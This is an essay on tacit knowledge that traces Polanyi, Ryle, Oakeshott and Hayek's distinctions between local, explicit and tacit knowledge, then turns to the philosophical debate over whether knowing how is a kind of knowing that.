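# Tacit Knowledge and the Limits of Articulation: Hayek on Practical and Explicit Knowledge

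## What it means to know more than one can say

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in their actions or judgments but cannot fully state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", which has become the usual summary of the idea. Philosophers use the term when they write about skill and economists use it when they write about markets, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

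A cyclist asked how they stay upright can say a few true things, such as that it helps to keep moving, look ahead and not grip too hard. But they cannot say what their hands and hips do from moment to moment to keep the bicycle balanced, and a confident answer may well be false. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that a person may have no idea how the balancing works, or quite the wrong idea, and still cycle happily.

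A four-year-old says "the big red ball", not "the red big ball". The child may object when an adult gets the order wrong, but cannot state the rule and does not know there is one. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and social theorist, began *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* (1963) with this ability of small children to follow rules of which they are "wholly unaware", and he thought everything we call skill was the same kind of ability. Hayek used "rule" to mean a regularity that guides what people do or perceive, whether or not they could state it.

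The third case is a host who comes back from the kitchen and senses at once that the room is tense. The host can say that it is tense and act on the impression, for example by changing the subject. The host may even mention that the room was too quiet, but cannot list the faces, postures and pauses that produced the impression. Polanyi noted that we similarly recognise the mood of a single face with only a vague idea of the signs we go by. Unlike the cyclist's balance and the child's good speech, which anyone can observe, the host's impression may be wrong.

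### Some definitions

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has stated in words, formulas or code that a suitably prepared reader can use. A railway timetable is explicit knowledge, and so is a mathematical proof, even though only readers who know the mathematics can use it. Inarticulate knowledge is knowledge that its holder has not put into words, whether or not anyone could. Inarticulable knowledge cannot be put into words, either by its holder or by anyone, and one has to specify which. Tacit knowledge is the general term for both kinds. Stephen Turner, a theorist of social practices whom McIntyre quotes in *The Critique of Scientism*, describes the tacit as unspoken and "often inarticulable", and much of the argument in this field is about how much tacit knowledge is inarticulable.

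The philosopher Thomas Nagel doubted that everything called tacit knowledge is knowledge. He was objecting to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who credits children with tacit knowledge of principles common to all human languages. Nagel held that a speaker can know a rule without ever having formulated it, but only if the rule could in principle be brought to the speaker's mind. He thought Chomsky's principles were too abstract for that, and that learning a first language may be an automatic process, like digestion. In *Tacit Knowing*, Malik (2021) replies that Nagel's conditions would also exclude what Bertrand Russell called knowledge by acquaintance, such as knowing a colour from having seen it, which does not consist of true or false beliefs and which philosophers usually accept as knowledge. Malik uses the cyclist for a separate argument, against definitions that count only justified true beliefs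 as knowledge. A physicist who studies the rider derives true statements about how the bicycle stays upright from what the rider does, so it would be strange to credit the physicist with knowledge and the rider with none.

That seems right, but it shows only that the cyclist knows how to ride, not that the cyclist knows any mechanics. Malik does not claim that the cyclist does, and says instead that the cyclist obeys the laws of physics without knowing them. A falling stone does too, but the cyclist has also acquired a competence and can exercise it well or badly.

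### Four situations under one word

In the term "tacit knowledge", "tacit" is the more troublesome word. *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons, takes Polanyi's motto as suggesting that the tacit is whatever is not "tellable". The meaning then depends on why the knowledge can't be told, and people use the word for at least four different situations.

Some knowledge goes unsaid only because nobody has bothered to say it. A shop manager knows that the back door sticks in wet weather and that the Thursday delivery always comes late. None of this is written down, but the manager could tell a new assistant all of it in two sentences. By the definition above, such knowledge is merely inarticulate, not tacit, because its holder could state it on request, although it is often called tacit.

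Sometimes a person cannot articulate what they know, but an observer can. Malik, following the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg, calls this the weak concept of tacit knowing. In the standard illustration, a physicist works out the mechanics of cycling, which the cyclist cannot explain. This is compatible with the view that all skill is ultimately knowledge of facts, because someone can state the facts even if the skilled person cannot.

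The strong concept of tacit knowledge, which Malik attributes to Polanyi, holds that nobody could put the knowledge into words under any circumstances. This is far harder to establish than the weak concept. A hundred failed attempts to describe a skill show only that it is difficult to describe, because the next attempt may succeed. Establishing the strong concept requires an argument that no description could ever succeed, which examples alone cannot provide.

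Finally, someone may be able to say perfectly well what they know without making the hearer any better at the task. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gives the example of a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim that comes to mind. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. The opponent lacks the ability to see which maxim fits the position on the board and to apply it.

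Polanyi comes close to inferring from this last situation that nobody could put the knowledge into words. He grants that a motion study, in which an observer breaks a skilled movement down into its parts, may identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. But he says such studies are always incomplete, because nobody acquires a skill just by learning its fragments, and the pupil still has to find the knack of putting them together. However, a pupil's failure to learn from a description does not prove that the description left something out. The description might be complete, and the pupil might only need practice. Polanyi would answer that whatever the pupil discovers in practice is exactly what the teacher could not tell. The bicycle example alone does not settle the disagreement over whether that discovery is further knowledge or only the body getting used to a task.

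Knowledge can be tacit because the person who has it cannot state it, or because hearing it stated does not enable someone else to use it. These are separate criteria, and one case can meet both. The cyclist's knowledge does. An observer can state at least a good part of what keeps the bicycle up, but the rider cannot, and a non-cyclist who reads the statement will still fall off. The child's knowledge of grammar is similar. Grammarians have written down many of the rules the child follows, but hearing them would not help a four-year-old. An adult learning the language from scratch might find them somewhat useful.

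All three classifications are provisional, and the host's case is harder. Someone with a recording of the party might be able to list the glances and silences the host responded to, in which case only the host can't articulate the knowledge. Or no such list may be enough, because each sign matters only in combination with the others. And if the guests were merely tired, the host was wrong and had no knowledge to classify.

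### Where the distinction came from

The modern discussion dates from the autumn of 1945, when Hayek and Ryle, working on quite different problems, presented its founding texts within about two months of each other. Hayek's essay on knowledge in society came out in the *American Economic Review* in September, and Ryle gave his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society on 5 November. Ryle argued that knowing how to do something, or know-how, is different from knowing that something is so, and cannot be built up out of it. He was opposing the view that to act intelligently is to consult a rule and then carry it out. According to Dougherty, in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, the address started a discussion among philosophers that is still going on.

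Hayek was arguing against central planning. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, had argued that a socialist state which owned all the factories and raw materials would have no market prices for them, and that without prices its planners could not work out which way of making a thing was the least wasteful. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, setting a price and adjusting it if stocks piled up or ran down. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, wrote that everyone agrees there must be planning, and that the dispute is about whether one authority should do it for the whole economy or many people should each do it for their own part. The answer depends on what Hayek called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, or local knowledge for short, such as knowing that a machine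 is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Such knowledge is dispersed among many people, and nobody has all of it. The statistics that reach a central board are a poor substitute, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. On Hayek's account, prices allow people to adjust to circumstances they have never heard of. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its users economise on it, and hardly any of them need to know why.

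Hayek's 1945 argument holds even for knowledge that people can easily put into words. The owner of the idle machine can report it in one sentence. The difficulty for the planner is that there are a great many such sentences, they go out of date quickly, and nobody can tell in advance which of them will matter. Hayek's best-known examples from 1945 are therefore more like the sticking door and the late delivery than the bicycle. He discussed what people are unable to say in other writings. Readers who credit the 1945 essay with a theory of tacit knowledge confuse the planner's difficulty with the problem of knowledge that can't be put into words.

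The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott came next, with the 1947 essay "Rationalism in Politics," which divides knowledge into technical and practical. Technical knowledge can be formulated in rules. Falck's *Romanticism in Politics* gives Oakeshott's examples: the technique of driving is in the driving manual and the Highway Code, and the technique of cookery is in the cookery book. A student can learn technical knowledge by heart, or take it as a correspondence course, and apply much of it mechanically. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and the rules are useless without it because it is the ability to interpret them.

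Oakeshott's lasting example is the cookery book. Anyone who can read can memorise the recipes. But suppose a recipe calls for simmering a sauce until it thickens. The book does not contain the judgement that this sauce, in this pan, is thick enough, and a reader who has never made a sauce will probably take it off too early or too late. A fuller book could add a temperature and a time, which would help, but the reader would still need to judge whether the cream was fresh enough and the pan heavy enough for the stated time to hold. Oakeshott's rationalist believes that the book contains all there is to know about cooking, and takes the same view of politics.

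Ryle had also used recipes as an example. Those of Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer, describe how good chefs cook, but a chef's excellence lies in the cooking and not in quoting her. McIntyre thinks Ryle and Oakeshott probably reached their versions independently. McIntyre also finds a weakness in Oakeshott's claim that the technical and practical parts are both present in every activity. Oakeshott's examples of cooking, painting and writing poems show that a cook needs more than a cookbook, but not that a cook needs one at all, since many good cooks have never used one.

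Oakeshott did not quite see Hayek as an ally, though the two seem natural allies. According to VoegelinView's *Hayek and Oakeshott on Rationalism*, he objected to *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's 1944 book against planning, because he thought a plan to resist all planning, though perhaps better than the opposite, was still politics by plan.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi gave the subject its vocabulary and made the broadest claim for it. Polanyi's examples included expert knowledge as well as skills such as cycling. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but Polanyi pointed out that this is useless to them until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Classifying insects likewise takes years of handling specimens. From cases like these, Polanyi argued that every explicit statement depends on a tacit understanding of it,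 so all knowledge ultimately rests on tacit knowing. If that is right, no body of knowledge can be wholly explicit, and the cookery book is just one everyday example.

These writers all had humans in mind, but their question also applies to machines, since a programmer can write down only what someone can state. *The Connectionist Mind* describes one reply, which is that experts and native speakers follow rules very fast and unconsciously, and that someone could in principle write those rules out. But a machine may also learn from examples without being told the rule, in which case it might acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words.

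## What Hayek distinguished, and when

Hayek drew two distinctions that readers often confuse. In the 1930s and 1940s he contrasted knowledge of general rules, such as the laws of chemistry, with knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle this week. From 1960 on he was more concerned with the contrast between what people can state and what they can only do. The two distinctions are independent. Anyone can state a very particular fact, such as that a machine is idle, but hardly any English speakers can state the general rule they all follow for ordering adjectives.

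The earlier contrast grew out of a puzzle about equilibrium, the state of an economy in which everyone's plans fit together. Economists analysing it usually assumed that people correctly foresee what others will do. In "Economics and Knowledge" (1937), Hayek asked how anyone would come by such knowledge. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division of labour, which economists had studied since the beginning of their discipline. He explained in a footnote that he meant more than skill, the knowledge people use in their own trade, because economists must also consider what people know about alternatives they never take up. Hayek had therefore noticed skill by 1937, but it was not his main interest.

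### The shipper, the estate agent and the arbitrageur

Hayek began the 1945 essay by setting aside a problem he thought was merely one of logic. If a single mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, it could in principle work out the best use of those resources. Nobody knows all that, so the question becomes who is best placed to use which knowledge. For scientific knowledge, Hayek conceded that a board of well-chosen experts might do best, although somebody would still have to choose them. For knowledge of particular circumstances, he thought that practically everybody has some advantage over everybody else. He complained that people looked down on those who made money from such knowledge, and he defended them with examples. Could the people in these examples have put what they knew into words?

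Hayek's shipper makes a living from tramp steamers, cargo ships that keep no fixed route and often sail partly empty. The shipper might know that a certain ship leaves Lisbon on Friday with half its hold free, which a clerk could chalk on a board. The idle machine is no harder to report. The estate agent deals almost entirely in temporary opportunities, such as when a flat falls vacant in March and a family has to move by Easter. An experienced agent may also sense, without being able to explain why, that the family will turn down anything on a main road, but Hayek doesn't mention knowledge of that kind. The arbitrageur buys a commodity where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive. This knowledge is the easiest to state, since it consists of two prices and the cost of transport between the two markets.

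Alongside the machine, Hayek lists the less-discussed case of knowing about somebody's skill that could be put to better use. Suppose a foreman knows that the night watchman used to be a first-rate welder. Hayek's example is the foreman's knowledge, which the foreman can state in one sentence, even though the watchman could not do the same for his skill at welding.

Most of this knowledge, then, is explicit or could easily be put into words, although its holder may prefer to keep quiet. An arbitrageur's profit, for example, disappears once others hear of the price gap.

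### What statistics leave out

Hayek separately argued that statistics cannot give a central authority all the details it needs to make decisions. Suppose a shipping ministry wants to know how much more freight the merchant fleet could carry. Its officials ask every port for the free space on each ship, add up the answers and get 40,000 tons. To do the sum, they have to treat a ton of space in Lisbon like a ton in Hull, and a refrigerated hold like one that last carried coal. An exporter with a load of fruit in Lisbon needs the details that the officials dropped. Since any statistic loses details of this kind, Hayek concluded that a planner would have to find some way of leaving the decisions that depend on them to the "man on the spot".

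He also thought that totals make an economy look calmer than it is. A country's monthly output of bricks may hardly change while individual brickworks break down, lose workers or run out of clay. Hayek disagreed with some statisticians who thought this steadiness came from random ups and downs cancelling out, because he thought there were too few items for that. Goods keep arriving because people adjust their arrangements every day, and one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. A planner who looks only at the total may conclude that there is little to decide.

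Every port in the example could state what it had free, and did, but the ministry lost the details when it added the reports together. The argument applies only to an authority that works from totals, not to one that could read every original report in time. That limit is one reason people still argue about machines and planning.

### What the price of tin conveys

Leaving decisions to people on the spot creates a new difficulty, because they know little about the rest of the economy. Hayek answered that they need to know very little about it. When screws of one size become hard to get, a manufacturer needs to know only how much harder they are to get than the alternatives, not why. A price expresses that comparison as a single number.

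In Hayek's tin example, tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. Hayek stressed that it does not matter which. A few people learn of the event directly and redirect some of the tin, and the price goes up. A cannery that has heard nothing finds tin more expensive and moves part of its production to glass jars. Glass then becomes scarcer too, so other users of glass economise, and the makers of substitutes for glass get new customers. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin without being ordered to. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He did not think the adjustment was ever perfect, and he accepted that prices guide it less well when they are rigid.

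The price of tin shows how scarce it is relative to other things, but not why, where or for how long. A cannery deciding how much tin to buy this month does not need those details, and Hayek was right to count their omission as a saving. They matter more to a cannery considering whether to build a glass-jar plant, because a strike that ends next week and a mine that has run out for good could produce the same price today. Prices for later delivery help, since they reflect what traders expect, but they are also summaries, so professional tin buyers read the trade news as well.

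*Markets and Metis* (2024) compares Hayek with James C. Scott, a political scientist who also criticised central planners for losing local knowledge. Scott thought that capitalist markets simplify in harmful ways too. If the only buyers of a forest pay for timber, for example, its price gives the owner no reason to preserve the grazing and firewood that villagers take from it. Hayek could answer that a price, unlike a plan, leaves the decision with people who have detailed knowledge of their own circumstances. That answer works well for the cannery, but it is weaker for the villagers, who have no part in the sale even though they know what the forest is worth to them.

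A price also does not convey skill. If tinsmiths become scarce, their wages rise, which may lead a young person to take up the trade. The wage conveys how much the skill is in demand, but nobody learns to work tin from it. The skill has to spread in some other way, and Hayek said little about how in 1945.

### Knowledge beyond the intellect

Hayek said much more about it in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960, definitive edition 2011), where he argued that we can say civilisation grows with knowledge only if "knowledge" includes more than what people can consciously state. A footnote refers to Ryle's address and to Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge*. The wider sense includes habits, skills, emotional attitudes, tools and institutions. Hayek regarded all of these as adaptations to past experience that developed as people gave up less suitable ways of doing things. Once a better tool is available,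 people use it without knowing why it is better or what the alternatives were. A carpenter uses an axe with a curved handle because that is how axes are made, and may never have tried a straight one.

This stretches the word "knowledge" a long way. Hayek wrote in the same chapter that knowledge exists only as the knowledge of individuals, which is hard to reconcile with counting a tool as knowledge. The carpenter's swing is tacit knowledge, because the carpenter shows it in action. The curve of the handle results from what earlier makers learned, and perhaps nobody now knows the reason for it. Hayek also admitted that some habits outlast their usefulness and become obstacles. Such a habit is still an adaptation to the past, but calling it knowledge is odd, just as it was odd to credit the host with knowing that the room was tense when the guests were only tired.

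The chapter does explain how unstated knowledge spreads. People imitate those who have been more successful, and they respond to signs such as prices or the approval and disapproval of others. Prices have become one signal among several. Fleetwood and Runde (1997), in *Hayek III*, date a new phase in Hayek's thought from 1960 because, in their account, he had gradually come to see that prices could not meet all of a society's needs for knowledge and that people must also follow social rules. Lewis and Lewin (2015) likewise hold that people need the knowledge supplied by both formal and informal rules if their plans are to fit together. For instance, a merchant who ships goods before being paid relies on both the price and the custom that buyers in the trade pay within thirty days.

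### Rules that people follow without stating them

Hayek's theory of such rules starts from language. His 1962 lecture *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* opens with small children's grammar and quotes the linguist Edward Sapir's remark that a child can speak the most difficult language with ease, while it takes an unusually analytical mind to define even the elements of what the child is doing. Hayek extended the point to carving, skiing, cycling and tying knots, using Ryle's term "know how". He also borrowed an example from the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an observer could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player calculates angles and forces, although the player does no such calculation. For Hayek, a skill is the ability to act according to rules that someone may be able to discover but that the skilled person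 need not be able to state.

That is the weak concept of tacit knowing, in which only the person who has the knowledge is unable to put it into words. Hayek ended the lecture with a much stronger claim, that a mind could never fully explain itself, but the examples of the child and the billiard player don't depend on it.

Six years later, Hayek (1968) applied the same idea to law in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*. He proposed that a rule governs what people do if someone who knew the rule could predict their actions. A rule can meet this condition even if none of those people know it in words. He called rules that someone has put into words "articulated" and the rest "non-articulated", and warned against confusing this distinction with the one between written and unwritten law. A tribe, for example, may hand down its customs in spoken formulas, which are unwritten but articulated.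 Hayek described the sense of justice as the ability to act on non-articulated rules and to notice when others break them.

This explains why judges can seldom reach a decision by deduction alone. A deduction needs stated premises, which only articulated rules can supply. If the stated rules lead to a result that conflicts with the unstated ones, people will not tolerate it. Hayek thought that equity, the part of English law that corrects strict legal rules, had developed this way. He added that probably no set of articulated rules can exist or be fully understood without a background of unarticulated ones.

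The fullest account is in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973, one-volume edition 1982). Hayek doubted that anyone had yet managed to state all the rules of fair play, although players and spectators often agree on when someone has broken them. He thought chiefs and judges began to put rules into words because they had to justify their orders or settle disputes. People in familiar situations know what to expect of one another, so they need a stated rule only in unusual cases, when two people who both mean to follow the custom disagree about what it requires.

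Suppose the custom at a fair is that a buyer who leaves a deposit on a horse may claim it until the market closes at sunset. One day a storm closes the market at noon. The seller sells the horse to somebody else at two, and the buyer comes back at four. Each has a case and is acting in good faith. A judge decides that a deposit holds until sunset whatever the weather. If the traders agree that the custom had always meant this, then on Hayek's account the judge has put into words a rule they already followed, rather than made a law.

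But it is unclear whether they had followed it, because no storm had ever closed the fair before, and their past conduct fitted the judge's rule and the seller's equally well. Hayek granted that it is often impossible to tell whether a judge has articulated an existing practice or stated a rule on which nobody had acted before. He said that a judge must choose a rule that fills a gap in the existing rules and preserves the order they make possible. Several rules might still meet that requirement.

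Grammar is a better case for Hayek than law because a linguist can test a proposed rule on new sentences and see which ones a child rejects. The traders agreed only after the judge had spoken, so their agreement may show that they found the decision sensible rather than that they already knew the rule.

Hayek thought that any particular unstated rule might eventually be put into words. In 1973 he wrote that the rules guiding action are often more general and abstract than anything language can "yet" express. He also described generations of judges creating the language in which such rules could be stated. A formula will usually omit parts of the practice and add things that were not in it, and it will depend on further rules that nobody has stated.

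### Three classes of knowledge

Fleetwood and Runde sort the knowledge in Hayek's writings into three classes, shown here with an example of each.

| Class | Example | How it can travel |
|---|---|---|
| General explicit | The temperature at which tin melts | In books and lectures, to anyone with the training to follow them |
| Local explicit | A steamer leaves on Friday with half its hold empty | By letter or telephone, if the sender knows whom to tell and the news arrives in time; a price may pass on its effect |
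| Tacit | A welder's skill, a child's grammar, a player's sense of fair play | By imitation and practice; an employer can also hire the person who has it |

The classification separates local knowledge from tacit knowledge, as Hayek's examples require. However, it divides only explicit knowledge into general and local, though tacit knowledge can be divided the same way. A machinist's feel for one old lathe is tacit, and it is local because it is of no use on any other lathe. Most English speakers' knowledge of English grammar is tacit and general.

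Hayek's examples after 1960 are mostly of general knowledge. In 1945 he attributed general knowledge to scientists, who could write it down, and knowledge of particulars to the people on the spot. By 1973 he credited ordinary people with knowing rules more abstract than any they could express. This is a larger change than adding tacit knowledge to a list.

### How far Hayek followed Polanyi

Hayek cited Polanyi repeatedly, and some of their passages sound alike. Polanyi too described skilled performance as following rules that the performer does not know as such. But Oguz (2010) found in *Hayek on tacit knowledge* that Hayek used the concept of tacit knowledge in many writings without accepting all its implications. Oguz thinks Hayek knew that Polanyi's tacit knowing differed from Ryle's knowing how, but preferred not to dwell on the difference.

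Hayek thought the knowledge people cannot state consists of rules. He had argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on psychology, that the mind works by classifying the stimuli it receives, and rules of action fit easily with that view. Polanyi was more interested in the act by which a person takes in many small clues and recognizes a face or a diagnosis. An observer might hope to list rules one by one, but it is less clear what it would mean to list such an act.

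They also disagreed about how far the tacit extends. Polanyi held that every explicit statement depends on a tacit understanding of it. Hayek treated explicit knowledge as a category of its own in *The Constitution of Liberty*. He came close to Polanyi's view in 1968, when he wrote that articulated rules "probably" need a background of unarticulated ones, but this claim was more tentative and covered only rules of conduct. If Polanyi was right, part of what the board of experts in Hayek's 1945 essay knew would be judgement acquired in the laboratory, which they could not put in a report. Hayek could have used this against the planners, since it suggests he had conceded too much to them, but it would also have blurred the line between scientific and local knowledge from which the essay starts.

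### Was the 1945 essay already about tacit knowledge?

Many readers think Hayek's essay was already about tacit, practical knowledge. De Sousa reads it this way in *Knowledge and Rules*, and writers on business management often list tacitness among the features of the knowledge Hayek described there. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* (1982) makes this reading easy to adopt because it presents a single theory of knowledge as running through all his work.

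There is evidence that Hayek distinguished practical from explicit knowledge, some of it from before 1945. In "The Present State of the Debate" (1935), he wrote that most of the knowledge used in production does not exist in ready-made form. It consists of a "technique of thought", in effect a skill, that allows an engineer to find new solutions quickly when circumstances change. In the 1945 essay he noted how much people in any occupation have to learn after their theoretical training. He also noted that firms with the same technical facilities can have very different costs, depending on the manager. Good managers probably could not explain everything they do differently.

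Near the end of the essay, Hayek quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that civilisation advances as people learn to do more things without thinking about them. Hayek added that people constantly use symbols and rules they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not have. This anticipates the argument of 1960, but it is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it seems, because the user of tin who responds to a price relies on what other people know, and those people may be able to state it.

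On the other hand, Hayek's examples of the shipper, the arbitrageur and the idle machine involve nothing that is hard to put into words. He even allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the same solution as the market, which would be a strange concession if he thought the decisive information could not be put into words. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he classified knowledge of ever-changing particular facts as explicit knowledge and used it to show that science does not exhaust even what people can consciously state. But in the footnote on these kinds of knowledge, he cited his essays of 1937 and 1945 as applying "the whole argument of this chapter" to economics, and that argument includes habits and skills. By 1960, at least, Hayek saw the two distinctions as parts of one case.

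The 1945 distinction can also be developed without mentioning tacit knowledge. Bylund (2026), in *Austrian Economics and Knowledge*, sorts economic knowledge by whether it is general or applied, and by whether it concerns the physical world or the market. Bylund draws on Hayek and Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, and adds time in order to separate a lack of knowledge from uncertainty about the future. None of these divisions depends on whether the holder can put the knowledge into words.

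Those who deny that Hayek had a theory of tacit knowledge in 1945 are therefore right about his argument. He mentioned skills that people could not have fully described, but none of his conclusions depended on that inability. De Sousa is right that Hayek had already been aware of such skills for ten years. Tacit knowledge would have strengthened his case against the planners in one respect, because a planning board with better telephones could have learned about more half-empty ships but could not have acquired the watchman's ability to weld.

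## Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Ryle, from whom Hayek borrowed the term "know how", used the name "intellectualists" for those who reject his distinction between know-how and knowledge of facts. They hold that a cyclist who knows how to ride knows some fact about riding, much as a clerk knows that the train leaves at nine. The dispute bears on what people can put into words, because people can usually state facts. If know-how is knowledge of a fact, it may seem that somebody could always write it down.

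### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued that if acting intelligently meant consulting a rule first, nobody could ever begin. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do something intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to do it, and must consider it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do, and they can do it well or badly.
3. So before considering the proposition, the person must intelligently consider another one, about how to consider the first.
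4. The same holds for that other proposition, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series of considerations before acting, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
6. But people do act intelligently, so the requirement in step 1 is false.

Ryle compared this to borrowing money. If nobody had any money, nobody could get any by taking out a loan. Similarly, some actions must be intelligent without getting their intelligence from an earlier act of thinking.

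Ryle also argued that giving his stupid chess player a further proposition about when to apply each maxim would not help, because the player would have to apply that proposition too. He considered the reply that good players know all these maxims "implicitly", but called it a shuffle, because a person could have the implicit knowledge as well and still play like a fool.

### The tortoise and the pupil

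Ryle took one of his examples from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), in which Achilles shows the Tortoise a short proof from geometry. The premises are (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, so Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still does not accept Z, so Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He says that logic will now force the Tortoise to accept Z, but there is always another premise of this kind to add.

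The Tortoise has all the information it needs and has accepted every rule that Achilles offers, but it does not draw the conclusion. Ryle retold the story with a dull pupil and a patient teacher. He concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, not knowing an additional fact. The philosopher Jason Stanley has replied that such a pupil does not really understand the premises, because understanding the word "if" includes being disposed to draw the conclusion. This reply is plausible, although it relies on a controversial theory of meaning. It also implies that understanding a sentence depends partly on what a person is ready to do with it, which is close to Ryle's view.

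Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to continue the series "add 2", and the pupil gets it right up to 1000 but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely answers that this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may take that explanation in an unexpected way too. Elek Lane notes that commentators widely agree that these remarks culminate in a paradox: no rule could determine what to do, because any action can be interpreted as agreeing with the rule.

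Wittgenstein's pupil, unlike the Tortoise, does act on the rule, but confidently applies it wrongly. No written rule settles how it should be applied, because anything written to settle that must itself be applied. McIntyre sees a similarity between this point and Ryle's argument about maxims. Wittgenstein still thought that people can follow rules, and that they usually do so without interpreting them, because they have been trained to react to a sign in a certain way and now do.

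This shows that know-how cannot consist merely in having the right words in mind. A careful intellectualist can agree and still hold that know-how is knowledge of a fact.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Most philosophers sided with Ryle until Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001). They denied that people must consider a fact in order to act on it. They drew on the work of Carl Ginet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives his example of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door. This person knows that the door opens that way and acts on the knowledge automatically, without putting it into words even silently. If people can use their knowledge of facts in this way, the regress never starts.

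The reply works against the argument as set out above, but philosophers have since revived the regress in other forms. Suppose a driver who is about to reverse remembers to check the blind spot. The driver did not decide to remember, but remembering was still intelligent, because the right knowledge came up at the right moment. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and all know-how is knowledge of facts, then some further fact must have guided the remembering, and so on. Intellectualists can answer that the remembering is only evidence of the driver's know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and that nothing further has to guide it. That stops the regress but doesn't explain why the right fact occurs to the good driver and not to the bad one, which is the difference Ryle wanted to understand. Stanley replies that Ryle has the same problem, because if people need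 something further to use a fact, they should also need it to use know-how.

Stanley and Williamson also used grammar to argue for their view. Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if there is some place where she knows she could find one. Similarly, they held, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. She needs to know only one way, just as a person who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

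Critics doubt that we can learn so much about the mind from English grammar, especially since other languages work differently. French speakers say that Marie *sait nager*, literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowing, and a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but does not know-to-play it. Defenders answer that such a speaker means John knows how people in general play, but not how to play himself. This explains why there is no contradiction, but it also means that a sentence about knowing "how" can be true of someone with no skill.

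### What "in a practical manner" means

As it stands, the analysis is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a non-swimmer, "That is a way you could swim too." The claim is true and the non-swimmer believes it, but would still drown in deep water. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, similarly imagines Sue, who has read many books about riding a bicycle. Rusu, in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, points out that knowing that you should kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score.

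Stanley and Williamson therefore added that Hannah must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and a person can think about the same thing in two ways without realising it. For example, a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire may stay calm until he realises that they are his own. The fact hasn't changed, but he now thinks about it differently. In the same way, according to Stanley and Williamson, the swimmer and the non-swimmer may know the same fact about a stroke, but only the swimmer knows it in the practical way.

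It is hard to say what this practical manner is. In the trousers case, the difference is that the man now thinks of the man in the mirror as "I", and we can say this without mentioning what he goes on to do. Several critics have objected that if all we can say about the practical manner is that people who know how to swim think of swimming in it, the theory explains know-how by means of know-how.

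Stanley later tried to do without the practical manner. The instructor's remark "you could swim that way" may mean that the non-swimmer could do so after training or in their present physical state. Stanley suggested that know-how requires knowing the second. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from Ephraim Glick. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body has not changed. She watches yesterday's recording of herself and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state. She now knows the required fact but would still drown. This suggests that intellectualists need the practical manner after all. Glick (2015), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, argues that their view fails even with it.

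Carlotta Pavese explains the practical manner more fully by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into smaller and smaller steps until the machine can execute each one directly. On Pavese's account, people think of a task practically when they represent it as steps they can carry out, combined in ways they can manage. The non-swimmer sees the whole stroke but cannot break it down into movements they can make. The account also helps answer Ryle's objection that people learn skills gradually, whereas they can learn a fact all at once by being told it, because a learner might master a practical representation step by step.

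Pavese's proposal describes what the non-swimmer lacks, so it is more than a new name for know-how. However, it builds ability into the grasp of the fact. The explanation ends with elementary steps that a person can just do, and on this account nobody can think of a task practically without being able to perform it. An intellectualist may say that these steps are too simple to count as know-how. A follower of Ryle will say that the abilities explain the know-how and the fact adds little. For swimming, at least, the follower of Ryle seems to have the stronger argument, since learning the fact without gaining the abilities does not help the non-swimmer.

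### The skier, the lucky reader and the amnesic patient

Stanley and Williamson thought a ski instructor might know how to perform a stunt without being able to perform it. If so, know-how is not an ability. Suppose the instructor used to do the stunt but has since ruined her knees. She can still spot a pupil's mistake and tell the pupil when to shift their weight, and it would be odd to say she has forgotten how to do it. McIntyre makes a similar point about a professional footballer with a serious knee injury.

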